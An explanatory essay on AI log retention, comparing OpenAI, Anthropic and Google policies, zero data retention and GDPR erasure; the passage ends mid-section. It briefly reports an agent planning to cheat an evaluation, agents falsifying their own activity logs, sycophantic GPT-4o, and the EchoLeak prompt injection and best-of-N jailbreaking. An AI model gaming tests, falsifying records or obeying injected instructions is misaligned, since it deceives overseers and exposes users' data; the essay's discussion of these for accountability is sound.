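# Who decides how long AI interaction and action logs are kept

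## What AI logs record and who can delete them

An AI log is a stored record of how someone used an artificial intelligence system and what the system did in response. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT leave records of conversations. AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, email accounts and command lines, also leave records of their actions. People disagree about how long to keep these records because a record that exposes a user's private life may also be the only evidence of what went wrong.

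The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The custodian, the party that physically holds the logs and can delete them, may be either of these or a third party. When a hospital buys a triage assistant from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, but the fullest record of a conversation may be held by a cloud company, or by a model developer that has never dealt with the hospital.

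### The kinds of record

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record generated by using an AI system, from prompts and replies to error codes and timestamps. That definition is sensible for researchers, but what happens to these records differs greatly by type.

An interaction log records a user's prompts and a model's replies, along with the time, account and settings. An action log records what an agent did: the tools it called, the files it changed and the messages it sent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Software called the harness turns the model's text into real commands and feeds the results back. Action logs grow quickly because a one-sentence instruction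 can set off many turns of this loop, though the user may see little beyond the final result.

Many models also produce a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. They also warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process behind the answer, so investigators should treat a trace as a lead, not as proof of how the model reached its answer.

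Developers and outside researchers create separate logs when they test models. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a testing framework that saves the complete context before each model call, every tool call and every change to the agent's memory or files, without exposing the recorder to the agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that researchers need this detail because a bare pass or fail can hide a shortcut or a dangerous action. It can also hide a refusal. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a model scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges, and only the transcripts showed that the agent had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous". Test logs mostly contain no customer's words, so no customer is in a position to demand that they be deleted or kept.

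Records of training runs cover the data, human feedback and learning methods behind each version of a model. They matter when a fault appears for all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

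A safety flag is a record that marks a log as a possible breach of the rules. The scanner that adds it may be a simple word search or another AI model. A flag can change how long the original log is kept. For example, OpenAI keeps images it has flagged as potential child sexual abuse material, for review and reporting, even when the customer has zero data retention. Zero data retention is a contract term under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. If the flagged text is deleted before the flag, nobody can check whether the flag was right.

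### One chat, from first message to deletion

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a conversation stays in the user's account until she deletes it. If the account belongs to a workspace her employer runs, the employer's retention policy may remove the conversation sooner. Temporary chats don't appear in her history, though OpenAI may still keep a copy for a limited time for safety purposes. Archiving a chat does not change how long it is kept.

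When she presses delete, the chat disappears from her view immediately, and OpenAI erases it from its systems within 30 days, with two exceptions. OpenAI may have to keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons. The chat may also have already been de-identified, meaning that details linking it to her were removed or masked. In that case, the text can remain stored apart from her account, and she has no obvious way to reach it. A file that she saved separately also remains until she deletes the file itself. Once the chat is gone from her account, neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it.

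The user can start a deletion, and the business customer can set a rule that triggers deletion without the user's involvement. OpenAI, as custodian, carries out both and initially decides whether an exception applies.

When someone uses a shop's or a bank's own chatbot that calls an OpenAI model, the business may keep a copy of the conversation in its own database. The same question can also leave two records at OpenAI under different rules, one in the abuse-monitoring logs and one in application state, which is the stored material that some features need to work. Zero data retention keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and turns off some storage of responses, but certain features may still store application state. The person who typed the question has no account with OpenAI, so they have no delete button for either record.

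### One agent task

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, opens files, runs commands and reads their output. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves everything that passes through its tools in a transcript on the programmer's own machine. The transcript is unencrypted plain text and will include a password if a command prints one.

On that machine the programmer can end the record's life at almost any point, or prevent its birth:

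- One setting stops Claude Code from writing transcripts at all.
- An automatic sweep deletes most transcripts once they reach a set age, which the programmer can change.
- A purge command lists what it is about to remove, asks for confirmation and warns that the step cannot be undone.

An employer can set the age limit centrally, because the organisation's settings override the programmer's own. But the transcripts are ordinary files, so anyone with the right permissions on the machine can delete them by hand.

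Anthropic may also hold a copy. The model does not run on the laptop, so Claude Code sends prompts and outputs over the network, and Anthropic's *Data usage* page sets a separate retention period for what the company keeps on its servers. Deleting the logs on the laptop does not delete that copy. If the task runs in Anthropic's cloud instead, Anthropic holds the session's record, and the user can delete the session there. The arrangement is different again when the user reaches Claude through another company's cloud. Amazon Bedrock encrypts stored data with keys that Amazon or the customer manages, while requests through Microsoft Foundry go on to Anthropic's infrastructure, so the company that bills the customer may not be the one that holds the data.

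OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* explains that disconnecting an app such as Gmail from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, only stops future access. Data that Codex has already brought into a chat stays there until the user archives and then deletes the chat, so users who only disconnect the app may wrongly think they have removed their data.

The payment service and the code repository may keep their own records of what the agent requested, which the programmer, employer and developer don't control. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents interact across organisations, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover. The evidence of such failures is also spread across organisations, and each can delete its part without telling the others.

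### Why an investigator wants every component's record

Besides one or more models, an agent may include filters that screen inputs, code that turns text into commands and classifiers that check outputs. Ezell and colleagues define an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, which covers both the interaction log and the action log. They want a separate log for each component, and their case study shows why.

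EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a user's email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions that made the model behind Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the details needed to determine exactly how and why Copilot followed the instructions.

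An investigator who has only the final output can see that data leaked. The model's full input would show the hidden instruction, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software would show whether a filter examined the email and let it through or never received it. The reasoning trace might help the investigator determine whether the model treated the attacker's command as a genuine request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures look the same from outside but need different repairs, so an investigator who cannot tell them apart cannot judge whether a patch is adequate.

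Even a complete activity log leaves out some relevant information. For example, screenshots from an agent operating a browser may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues still recommend that developers and deployers store complete records by default for an initial period, and longer if they are needed for an investigation. They acknowledge that privacy concerns and storage costs are reasons against this, and that a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention.

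### Four powers over a log

Different people can hold the powers to decide what an AI system records, how long the custodian keeps it, who may read it and who may delete it. People who argue about AI logs tend to conflate these four powers.

What a system records limits what anyone can later learn from its logs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that reads customer records and emails out something it should not have. If a rule requires human approval for such an email but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events it contains. If the log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked, a retry that evaded the check looks compliant. Ordinary software logging offers little protection against these gaps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production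 AI Agents* (2026) points out that programmers' debugging logs are not guaranteed to be complete.

The retention period is the time a custodian keeps a log before deleting it. It does not depend on how much the log contains, so a company can record everything and keep it for a day.

An employer may have good reason to keep its coding agents' transcripts without letting managers browse them. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) warns that figures on retries and cost per programmer could be used to rank staff, and proposes reporting them only for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified. Some objections to keeping logs for a long time are really objections to how many people can read them, and restricting access would answer those objections without deleting any logs.

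Security specialists have long treated log deletion as a separate problem. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls from the US standards body NIST, one on dividing sensitive duties and one on protecting audit records from unauthorised change or deletion. However, most agents write a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that in July agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs.

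Deletion also differs from the other powers because nobody can undo it. A custodian that has kept logs too long can still delete them, and one that has let too many people read them can withdraw access, though it cannot recover what those people copied. A failure to record is also permanent, as Nian and colleagues stress, because no one can recreate evidence that the system never captured. But the designer of a log does not know in advance what a given entry will show, whereas someone deleting an entry can read it first. In experiments with missing logs, Nian and colleagues recovered part of the information about responsibility, which is useful but helps little when a dispute depends on a single message.

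### The custodian's conflict of interest

A custodian's ability to read logs before deleting them matters most when the custodian is also the developer. A developer runs the systems and has the documentation needed to interpret the records, so it can usually give a fuller account of an incident than anyone else. But that account may expose the developer's own faulty filter or ignored warning. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings, and that outsiders cannot hold them accountable while incident reports stay internal. This conflict of interest raises the question of whether developers should decide what to delete, though it does not show that they destroy evidence, and much routine deletion happens because users want it.

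At present, several parties influence how long logs are kept, and their demands often conflict. Developers set default policies, which differ. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to require retention on its most capable models, while OpenAI is seeking a way to keep offering zero retention. Business customers negotiate contracts that shorten or eliminate the retention period. Privacy law adds storage limitation, the rule that a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires logging for high-risk systems, meaning those in its listed uses or regulated products. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes its requirement that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Other statutes also impose record-keeping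 duties, and regulators can order a company to keep particular files. Courts can issue a preservation order, which requires a party to keep specified records that it would otherwise delete. In 2025, such an order was applied to ChatGPT in a lawsuit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI challenged the demand, saying it did not align with its privacy standards, but complied in the meantime. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was preserving chats that users had already deleted.

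## How long developers keep logs when no law compels them

When no statute or court order sets a retention period, the developer's policy, the customer's contract and the user's settings determine how long a log is kept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish most of these periods, which range from 72 hours to seven years, though some records have no end date.

### The published periods

The terms below cover consumer chats, business accounts and traffic through an API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. They come from OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and API documentation; Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*; and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, *Abuse monitoring*, and documentation for Workspace and Cloud.

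| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed end date; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days more | Up to 30 days more | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary chats | A limited time, for safety | Up to 30 days in business accounts | 72 hours |
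| API traffic | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store more | Up to 30 days | 55 days on the Gemini API; on Google Cloud, flagged prompts only for most Google models |
| Business accounts | Administrators set the period in Enterprise and Edu | Until the user deletes the chat | Administrators choose 3, 18 or 36 months for the Gemini app |
| Chats used for training | De-identified copies may outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years for chats that people review, detached from the account |
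| Content flagged for safety | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years for the text, 7 for the classifier's score | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud |

When Anthropic's automated system flags a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven, the longest period in the table. It could therefore hold a score on a customer's chat for five years after deleting the chat itself.

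Safety exceptions like this one mostly help a developer catch users who break its rules. If a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, the patient has broken no policy, so a misuse classifier may not flag the chat, and it would then be deleted on the ordinary schedule. Google's human reviewers are more likely to catch such a case because they also assess whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate or harmful, though they read only a subset of chats.

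A user can also lengthen retention without meaning to by giving feedback. If she presses the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the data associated with her feedback for five years. Google normally keeps a Gemini user's chats for 72 hours if she has turned off saved activity. If she submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats and may keep them for up to three years, disconnected from her account.

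### Who sets the period and who can change it

Users have the most control over ordinary consumer chats, which they can delete at any time. Consent to training is harder to undo. If a user lets Anthropic train on her chats and later deletes one, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, but the chat still influences any model already trained on it.

In a business account, the employer often decides how long logs are kept, instead of the user. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise decide how long content stays, whereas OpenAI's 2025 terms for the smaller Team plan left that to each user. Administrators of Google Workspace can indefinitely keep employees' conversations with Gemini in apps such as Gmail and Docs, and can stop employees from deleting them. An employee who has read only the consumer terms could easily misunderstand who controls these records.

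Contracts matter most for API and cloud traffic. Google logs suspicious prompts to its ordinary models only for customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. Equally risky prompts can therefore be kept for 90 days or not logged at all, depending on the customer's contract.

Customers may also have their own logs. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a customer-owned log of Gemini API calls, separate from Google's abuse-monitoring log. Google turns this log on by default for one of its two main interfaces, and does the same for the other in projects created from 26 October 2026. The project's owner can turn it off. Google says entries expire after 55 days unless the customer changes the setting.

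Developers set the defaults behind all of these arrangements and can change them. In September 2025 Google kept flagged cloud prompts for up to 30 days, and it now keeps them for up to 90. Anthropic kept feedback for ten years in 2024 and now keeps it for five. Even a signed agreement gives limited protection against such changes, and a customer with zero data retention today may not get it on the next model. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers if it notifies them in writing first. Anthropic can make retention compulsory for a new model by adding the model to a list.

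### How zero data retention works

At OpenAI, zero data retention works in this order:

1. The customer applies, and OpenAI decides whether to approve it. The customer accepts responsibility for its users' conduct and for any reports the law requires.
2. An administrator turns the control on for the whole organisation or for a single project.
3. A request arrives. Automated safety systems check that interaction on its own, and the model answers.
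4. OpenAI leaves the prompt and the answer out of its abuse-monitoring logs. If the customer's software asks OpenAI to store the response, OpenAI ignores the request.

Google achieves a similar result by stripping the content and identifying details, such as IP addresses, before it writes the log entry, according to its *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*. This leaves an empty entry marked as sanitised. In both cases, a customer that wants a record of what its AI system did has to make one itself.

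OpenAI's zero-retention option excludes much of what an agent needs. OpenAI's interfaces for agents, saved conversations, uploaded files and batches of requests may store material until the customer deletes it, even when zero retention is on. A company that wants OpenAI to keep nothing must build its agent without these features and store the history on its own machines.

Google leaves more to the customer's programmers. One of its interfaces saves the state of a conversation by default, and the programmer must turn this off in the request. If the programmer forgets, Google can end up keeping a record that the customer believed its agreement had ruled out. OpenAI's control prevents this by automatically overriding any request that would save the conversation. Google also stores prompts and output for 30 days when the customer lets Gemini consult Google Search or Google Maps, and the customer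 cannot turn this storage off.

To answer repeated prompts faster, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its processors for up to 24 hours. Google keeps similar data in memory for the same period and states that this does not violate zero data retention. When an agent calls another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the agent sends. OpenAI's exception for flagged child-abuse images also applies.

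### Whether the most capable models allow it

Anthropic is the only one of the three that excludes its strongest generally available models from zero retention by default. Its *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer. Existing terms still apply to older Claude models.

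The rule, in force since June 2026, also applies when customers use the model through other companies' clouds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the customer has agreed to share data with the model's provider. A company that buys directly from Anthropic can enable 30-day storage in one workspace, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains, and keep zero retention in its others.

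Anthropic's main reason for keeping logs is that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each variation may look merely odd on its own. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case of a thief using stolen credentials, who looks like a legitimate customer until someone compares the traffic with that customer's normal activity.

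This is a good argument for keeping some record of requests, because a scanner can't detect that a request is one of two hundred versions if the earlier ones have been deleted. It is a weaker argument for 30 days of retention, and Anthropic asked only for "a meaningful period of time" when it announced the safeguards. It also doesn't follow that Anthropic has to hold the text. However, by default nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

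In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agrees that serious risks may show up only across several interactions, and gives the example of an agent that carries on after the user has told it to stop. But OpenAI wants to keep offering zero retention, so its Private Safety Processing system stores the content on infrastructure that the customer controls and lets automated systems look for patterns in it. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, but its staff do not see the underlying text unless the customer shares it.

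OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for a given model, though it has not excluded its frontier models as a class. If it does withdraw it, its terms provide two fallbacks. Under the first, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Under the second, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep flagged content and have people read it.

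Google falls between the two. It may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days on the "Cyber Permissive" version of its Gemini 4 Argon model. The logs stay inside the customer's own cloud environment, and Google's staff cannot review them if the customer has a Master Agreement. Google describes this as "ZDR-aligned", a loose use of the abbreviation for zero data retention, since the logs can last a month. Google also hosts other developers' models. In August, the models it designated for full 30-day logging were all Anthropic's. The list now includes OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, although a customer can avoid the logging if the model's developer approves zero retention.

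Anthropic has since relaxed its rule. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, a customer can keep the monitored data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data and send alerts to the customer. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, though Anthropic may withdraw the option. The offer does not include Mythos.

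Both companies are therefore moving towards logs held by someone other than the developer. That may be enough to detect an attacker, but an accident investigator would still depend on a log holder with a stake in what the records show. For example, a bank whose agent has lost a client's money may be no more willing than Anthropic to preserve the logs.

### The commercial case for deleting early

Business customers give practical reasons for not wanting a developer to hold their text. Anthropic consulted more than 100 of them about the new safeguards, and many said that each additional company holding their data means notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Some work under rules about who may read legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not qualify. OpenAI likewise mentions health data, financial records and unpublished research. Both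 companies were announcing products that addressed these complaints, so their accounts are not neutral, but the complaints are specific and easy to believe.

Retention policies also affect sales. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch* called the June policy "a big unforced error", given that rivals still offered zero retention. That is an analyst's opinion, but Anthropic did change course within months, which suggests that customers' objections influenced the decision. A developer that keeps logs for safety bears the commercial cost alone, while competitors can advertise that they keep nothing.

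Storage costs money as well, and agents produce far more text than chatbots. Under Anthropic's new arrangement, customers pay their cloud provider to store the data, read and write it, and move it out, so some will presumably keep less.

Keeping logs longer also increases the risk of exposure. If traffic is steady, the amount of stored text rises in proportion to the retention period, and so does the amount a thief could take in one breach. Deleted text is also beyond the reach of most legal demands. The 2025 court order that suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion did not affect zero-retention traffic, because OpenAI had not stored any of it.

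Most of these are reasons for a developer not to keep readable text for long, but they apply less to the customer, because the secrets in the text are the customer's own.

### The safety case for keeping logs longer

Ezell and colleagues compare AI agents with aircraft. Aviation authorities collect detailed reports on accidents and near misses, which investigators use to explain single cases and to find patterns across many. Short retention is a particular problem for near misses because no one has been harmed, so a complaint is unlikely before the log is deleted. A pattern may also become visible only after many cases.

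Existing AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that these reports usually lack sensitive details such as the agent's written reasoning. If whoever holds the logs deletes them, a public archive is unlikely to have another copy.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete records for an initial period. This suggests a graded rule that would restrict zero retention and require longer storage where an agent can do more damage. They describe an agent with access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. A chatbot that suggests newsletter titles cannot do that, so there is little reason to keep its logs as long.

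Anthropic's list of Covered Models is based on capability, but risk also depends on how a model is used. By default, Anthropic keeps logs even when a Fable model is doing a low-risk task such as writing greeting cards. But a customer with zero retention could let an older Claude model make payments and leave no record at Anthropic. Basing retention on use would cover those payments, but a developer would need to know what its customers use the model for, and customers who want privacy may not want to tell it.

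### An illustration: retention against delay in discovery

How long developers need to keep logs depends on how quickly people find faults. The calculation below uses an invented delay for illustration, not an estimate of the delays in the 2026 incidents.

Suppose that an agent makes an error once, that the only evidence is in one log, and that someone discovers the error after a random delay. If an undiscovered error is equally likely to come to light on any given day, the delay follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Let m be the average delay and T the retention period. The log still exists on discovery if the delay is shorter than T, and the share of errors for which this is true is:

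1 − exp(−T/m)

With an average delay of six months, a retention period of 30 days preserves the log in about 15% of cases. Google's 55 days on the Gemini API would preserve it in about 26%, and 90 days in about 39%. Six months, also the EU AI Act's minimum for logs of high-risk systems, gives 63%, and 24 months gives 98%.

The first six months of storage therefore preserve far more evidence than the next eighteen. Exposure keeps growing at the same rate, though. With steady traffic, a custodian that keeps logs for 24 months holds about 24 times as much text as one that keeps them for 30 days. The average delay in finding errors matters as much as the retention period. If people found errors after one month on average, keeping logs for 30 days would preserve 63% of the logs instead of 15%.

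Real delays probably do not follow such a smooth curve. If half of all errors come to light after a week on average, because a customer complains, and the other half after a year, the overall average is still about six months. But keeping logs for 30 days then preserves about 53% of them, and keeping them for 24 months preserves 93% instead of 98%. Short retention looks much better under these assumptions, but almost all of the evidence it loses concerns the errors that were hard to notice.

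The formula also treats every error as equally serious and gives no weight to privacy. It assumes that someone stops the deletion on the day an error is discovered. It covers only errors that happen once. A recurring fault will appear in new logs whenever someone looks, although the record of its first victim may be gone.

The delay itself also depends on retention. Some faults come to light only because someone rereads old logs, and if the custodian has deleted them, nobody may ever find the fault. The average leaves out faults that are never found, so a developer that calculated m from the faults it had found would get too low a figure and conclude that its short retention period was working well.

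## Privacy law as a reason to delete

Developers choose most of their retention periods, but when their users are in Europe, the law limits how long they can keep identifiable chats. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A chat saved under someone's account is personal data. Most of the duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, rather than on the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The developer is normally the controller for its own consumer chatbot, as a bank is for the chatbot on its website.

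### What the GDPR requires

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR favour deletion. Data minimisation limits personal data to what the controller's stated purpose requires. A developer that bills customers by volume may record how much text they sent, but it does not need the text itself for billing. Storage limitation requires the controller to delete personal data or make it anonymous once the purpose no longer requires identifiable data.

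*How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed*, a page from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, confirms that the GDPR sets no specific retention periods for different types of data. The controller must work out a period based on its purpose, tell users the period (or how it will decide) when it collects the data, and be able to justify it later. The 30-day period in several developers' policies is therefore a business decision and does not come from the GDPR. A developer could reasonably argue for keeping some logs longer if it named the investigation of harmful outputs as a purpose and could show that such investigations often start months after the event.

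But a developer can't name just any purpose for keeping logs. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Meta could use personal data on the grounds that law enforcement needed it. Applying that ruling, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, states in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a private company can't rely on its "legitimate interests" to stockpile data for the police when this is unrelated to its own business. The privacy group noyb, commenting on a draft of the guidelines, quotes the part of the ruling that accepts such processing where a legal obligation makes it necessary. So a government that wants chat logs kept for the police would have to pass a law requiring it. Keeping logs to find faults in a developer's own model is different, because that is part of the developer's business.

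### Enforcement, and California's version

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to respect people's data rights. Actual fines can be far smaller. In a case from before 2025, Finland's regulator fined a private parking company €75,000, partly because it had not deleted personal data it no longer needed. A court in Helsinki cut the fine to €70,000, and the Supreme Administrative Court refused the company permission to appeal.

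The Finnish case appears in the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), for which 32 authorities collected answers from 764 controllers. These were organisations of many kinds, not AI developers in particular. Some controllers, especially small ones, had trouble setting retention periods. One kept data from all its activities for the longest period that any of them required. Others treated closing an account as erasure, although the personal data stayed in their internal systems. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average", but they selected controllers in different ways and relied largely on what controllers reported about themselves.

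California gives its residents a similar right under the California Consumer Privacy Act. A resident can ask a business covered by the Act to delete personal information collected from them, and the business normally has 45 days to respond. The Act also bars a business from keeping personal information for longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. One exception is well suited to AI logs because it lets a business keep information that it reasonably needs to find and fix errors that stop its product from working as intended. The GDPR's list of exceptions to erasure has no equivalent. Since the California right covers information collected from the consumer, a developer might also argue that it does not extend to everything the model wrote back.

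### One erasure request

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a consumer chatbot that she has kidney disease and asks which painkiller she can take. The model recommends one that is dangerous for her, and she spends a week in hospital. Four months later she asks the developer to erase the chat, which also contains a long passage about her divorce.

The developer has one month to tell her what it has done, or up to three if the request is complex. It first checks whether she has one of the six grounds for erasure in Article 17(1). She could say that the developer no longer needs the chat, or withdraw her consent if the developer had relied on it. Her request is stronger for her medical details, because Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data unless a specific exception applies. If the developer was relying on her explicit consent and she withdraws it, the developer needs another exception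 to keep storing those details.

One exception to the right to erasure, Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR, applies where EU or national law requires the controller to keep the data. If the chatbot were a high-risk system, the developer could cite the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs, although Article 19 of that Act lets data-protection law provide otherwise. A general chatbot used at home is probably not high-risk, so this exception is unlikely to help the developer.

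Article 17(3)(e) is more promising for the developer because it covers data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and a week in hospital could well lead to one. The developer would still have to explain why it needs this chat for that claim. More than a dozen authorities told the EDPB about difficulties with the exceptions, including that some controllers applied them automatically without looking at the individual request.

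Even when an exception applies, the Board recommends that the developer either restrict the data, which broadly means storing it without otherwise using it, or move it to a separate system. The exception also covers only the data the developer needs to keep. The passage about the divorce has no bearing on the painkiller, so the developer should remove it if doing so wouldn't cast doubt on the rest.

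The exceptions in Article 17 allow a developer to refuse an erasure request but don't require it to. The developer can therefore read the chat before deciding. If the model's recommendation would hurt the developer's case, it can grant the victim's request and delete the evidence. If the chat instead shows that the victim ignored three warnings, it can refuse and keep the chat for its defence. Another law or a court may still forbid the deletion.

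The woman would do better to ask the controller to restrict her data, if she knows she can. Article 18 allows this when she needs the data for a legal claim and the controller no longer needs it. She can also ask for a copy before she asks for erasure. The EDPB lists it as good practice to offer people a copy first and to warn them what they will lose if the data is permanently deleted. A chatbot developer could put such a warning next to the delete button at almost no expense.

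Even after a deletion request succeeds, copies may survive for a while in backups. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about this, and some controllers just wait for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. This is bad for privacy, and investigators can't rely on these copies either, because they may disappear at any time.

### Why a foreign court order is not enough

Many of the largest AI developers are American, so an American judge may order them to keep a European's chats. Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing, which needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1). One of these is compliance with a legal obligation, but Article 6(3) limits it to obligations under EU law or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject, so a US court order does not qualify. The exception to the right to erasure for legal obligations, in Article 17(3)(b),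 has the same limit.

Under Article 48, a non-EU court or authority's order that a company transfer or disclose personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The EDPB says that a foreign request is not in itself a legal basis for processing the data or a ground for transferring it. An agreement that lets foreign authorities approach private companies directly could make the request a legal obligation that Article 6 recognises. In June 2025 the EDPB knew of few such agreements, and the one it gave as an example was not yet in force.

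The article is less relevant to an order to keep chats where they are, since keeping data is not transferring it. It also doesn't apply when a US court addresses its order to a US parent company. If the parent then asks its European subsidiary for the data, the subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer, and the US order alone provides neither.

Even so, obeying an American court is not automatically unlawful. The company can look for another basis, most plausibly its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the rights of its users. The Board accepts that basis for disclosures to foreign authorities only in exceptional circumstances. The erasure exception for legal claims is not expressly limited to European claims, so it may cover chats needed in a foreign lawsuit. Keeping a few hundred chats that a claimant has identified would be much easier to defend than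 keeping millions from people who have never heard of the case. In *The New York Times* lawsuit, OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve chats came to exclude European ones.

### The case for deletion

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. They describe symptoms before they see a doctor, ask about crimes before they see a lawyer, and discuss their marriages and sex lives. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sexuality, religion and politics, and a few months of one person's chats may touch on all of these. Much of what people tell chatbots also concerns others who never agreed to have it shared, such as a husband whose wife describes his drinking.

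Whoever holds these records can lose them to a thief or be forced to hand them over. In *US v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* also cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found at least a dozen court cases in which chatbot logs were used as evidence. According to TechRadar, a woman in Florida was charged after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations for human review and the company contacted the police without waiting for a court.

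The custodian can also find new uses for the logs it holds, change its policy on who can see them, be sold, or run out of money. Deletion is the one protection that doesn't depend on how the custodian behaves in ten years' time. An engineer at Proton, which sells a privacy-focused AI assistant, told TechRadar that "you can't hand over what you can't read". The argument is sound, although Proton profits from it.

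Leaks can't be reversed either, which weakens the point that deletion is special because it is irreversible. If someone publishes a patient's chats about an abortion or a psychotic episode, deleting them later doesn't help her. And since the great majority of chats presumably record no accident, keeping everything exposes a very large number of people for the sake of a few investigations.

### What deletion costs the same users

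This argument is meant to protect people like the woman in Lyon, but she would also need the log. Without it, if she says that the chatbot recommended the painkiller, the developer can reply that it has no record of this. A screenshot would help, but it wouldn't show which version of the model answered, what hidden instructions it had, or whether a safety filter failed.

Someone whose loan application an AI system misread may receive only a rejection and not know that anything went wrong. He then has no reason to take a screenshot or to ask for restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR, and his record may have expired by the time a journalist or regulator discovers the fault. Deletion can also affect other users. If a hundred people with kidney disease get the same bad advice, each has a good reason to delete the chat, but if they all do, the logs will no longer show that the error was repeated.

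I think this reply is strong against automatic deletion on a short schedule, where nobody asked the user what she wanted.

The argument for keeping a log is weaker when the user knows she was harmed and still wants the chat deleted. Keeping it would mean storing her medical history against her will for the benefit of strangers.

### Removing the names

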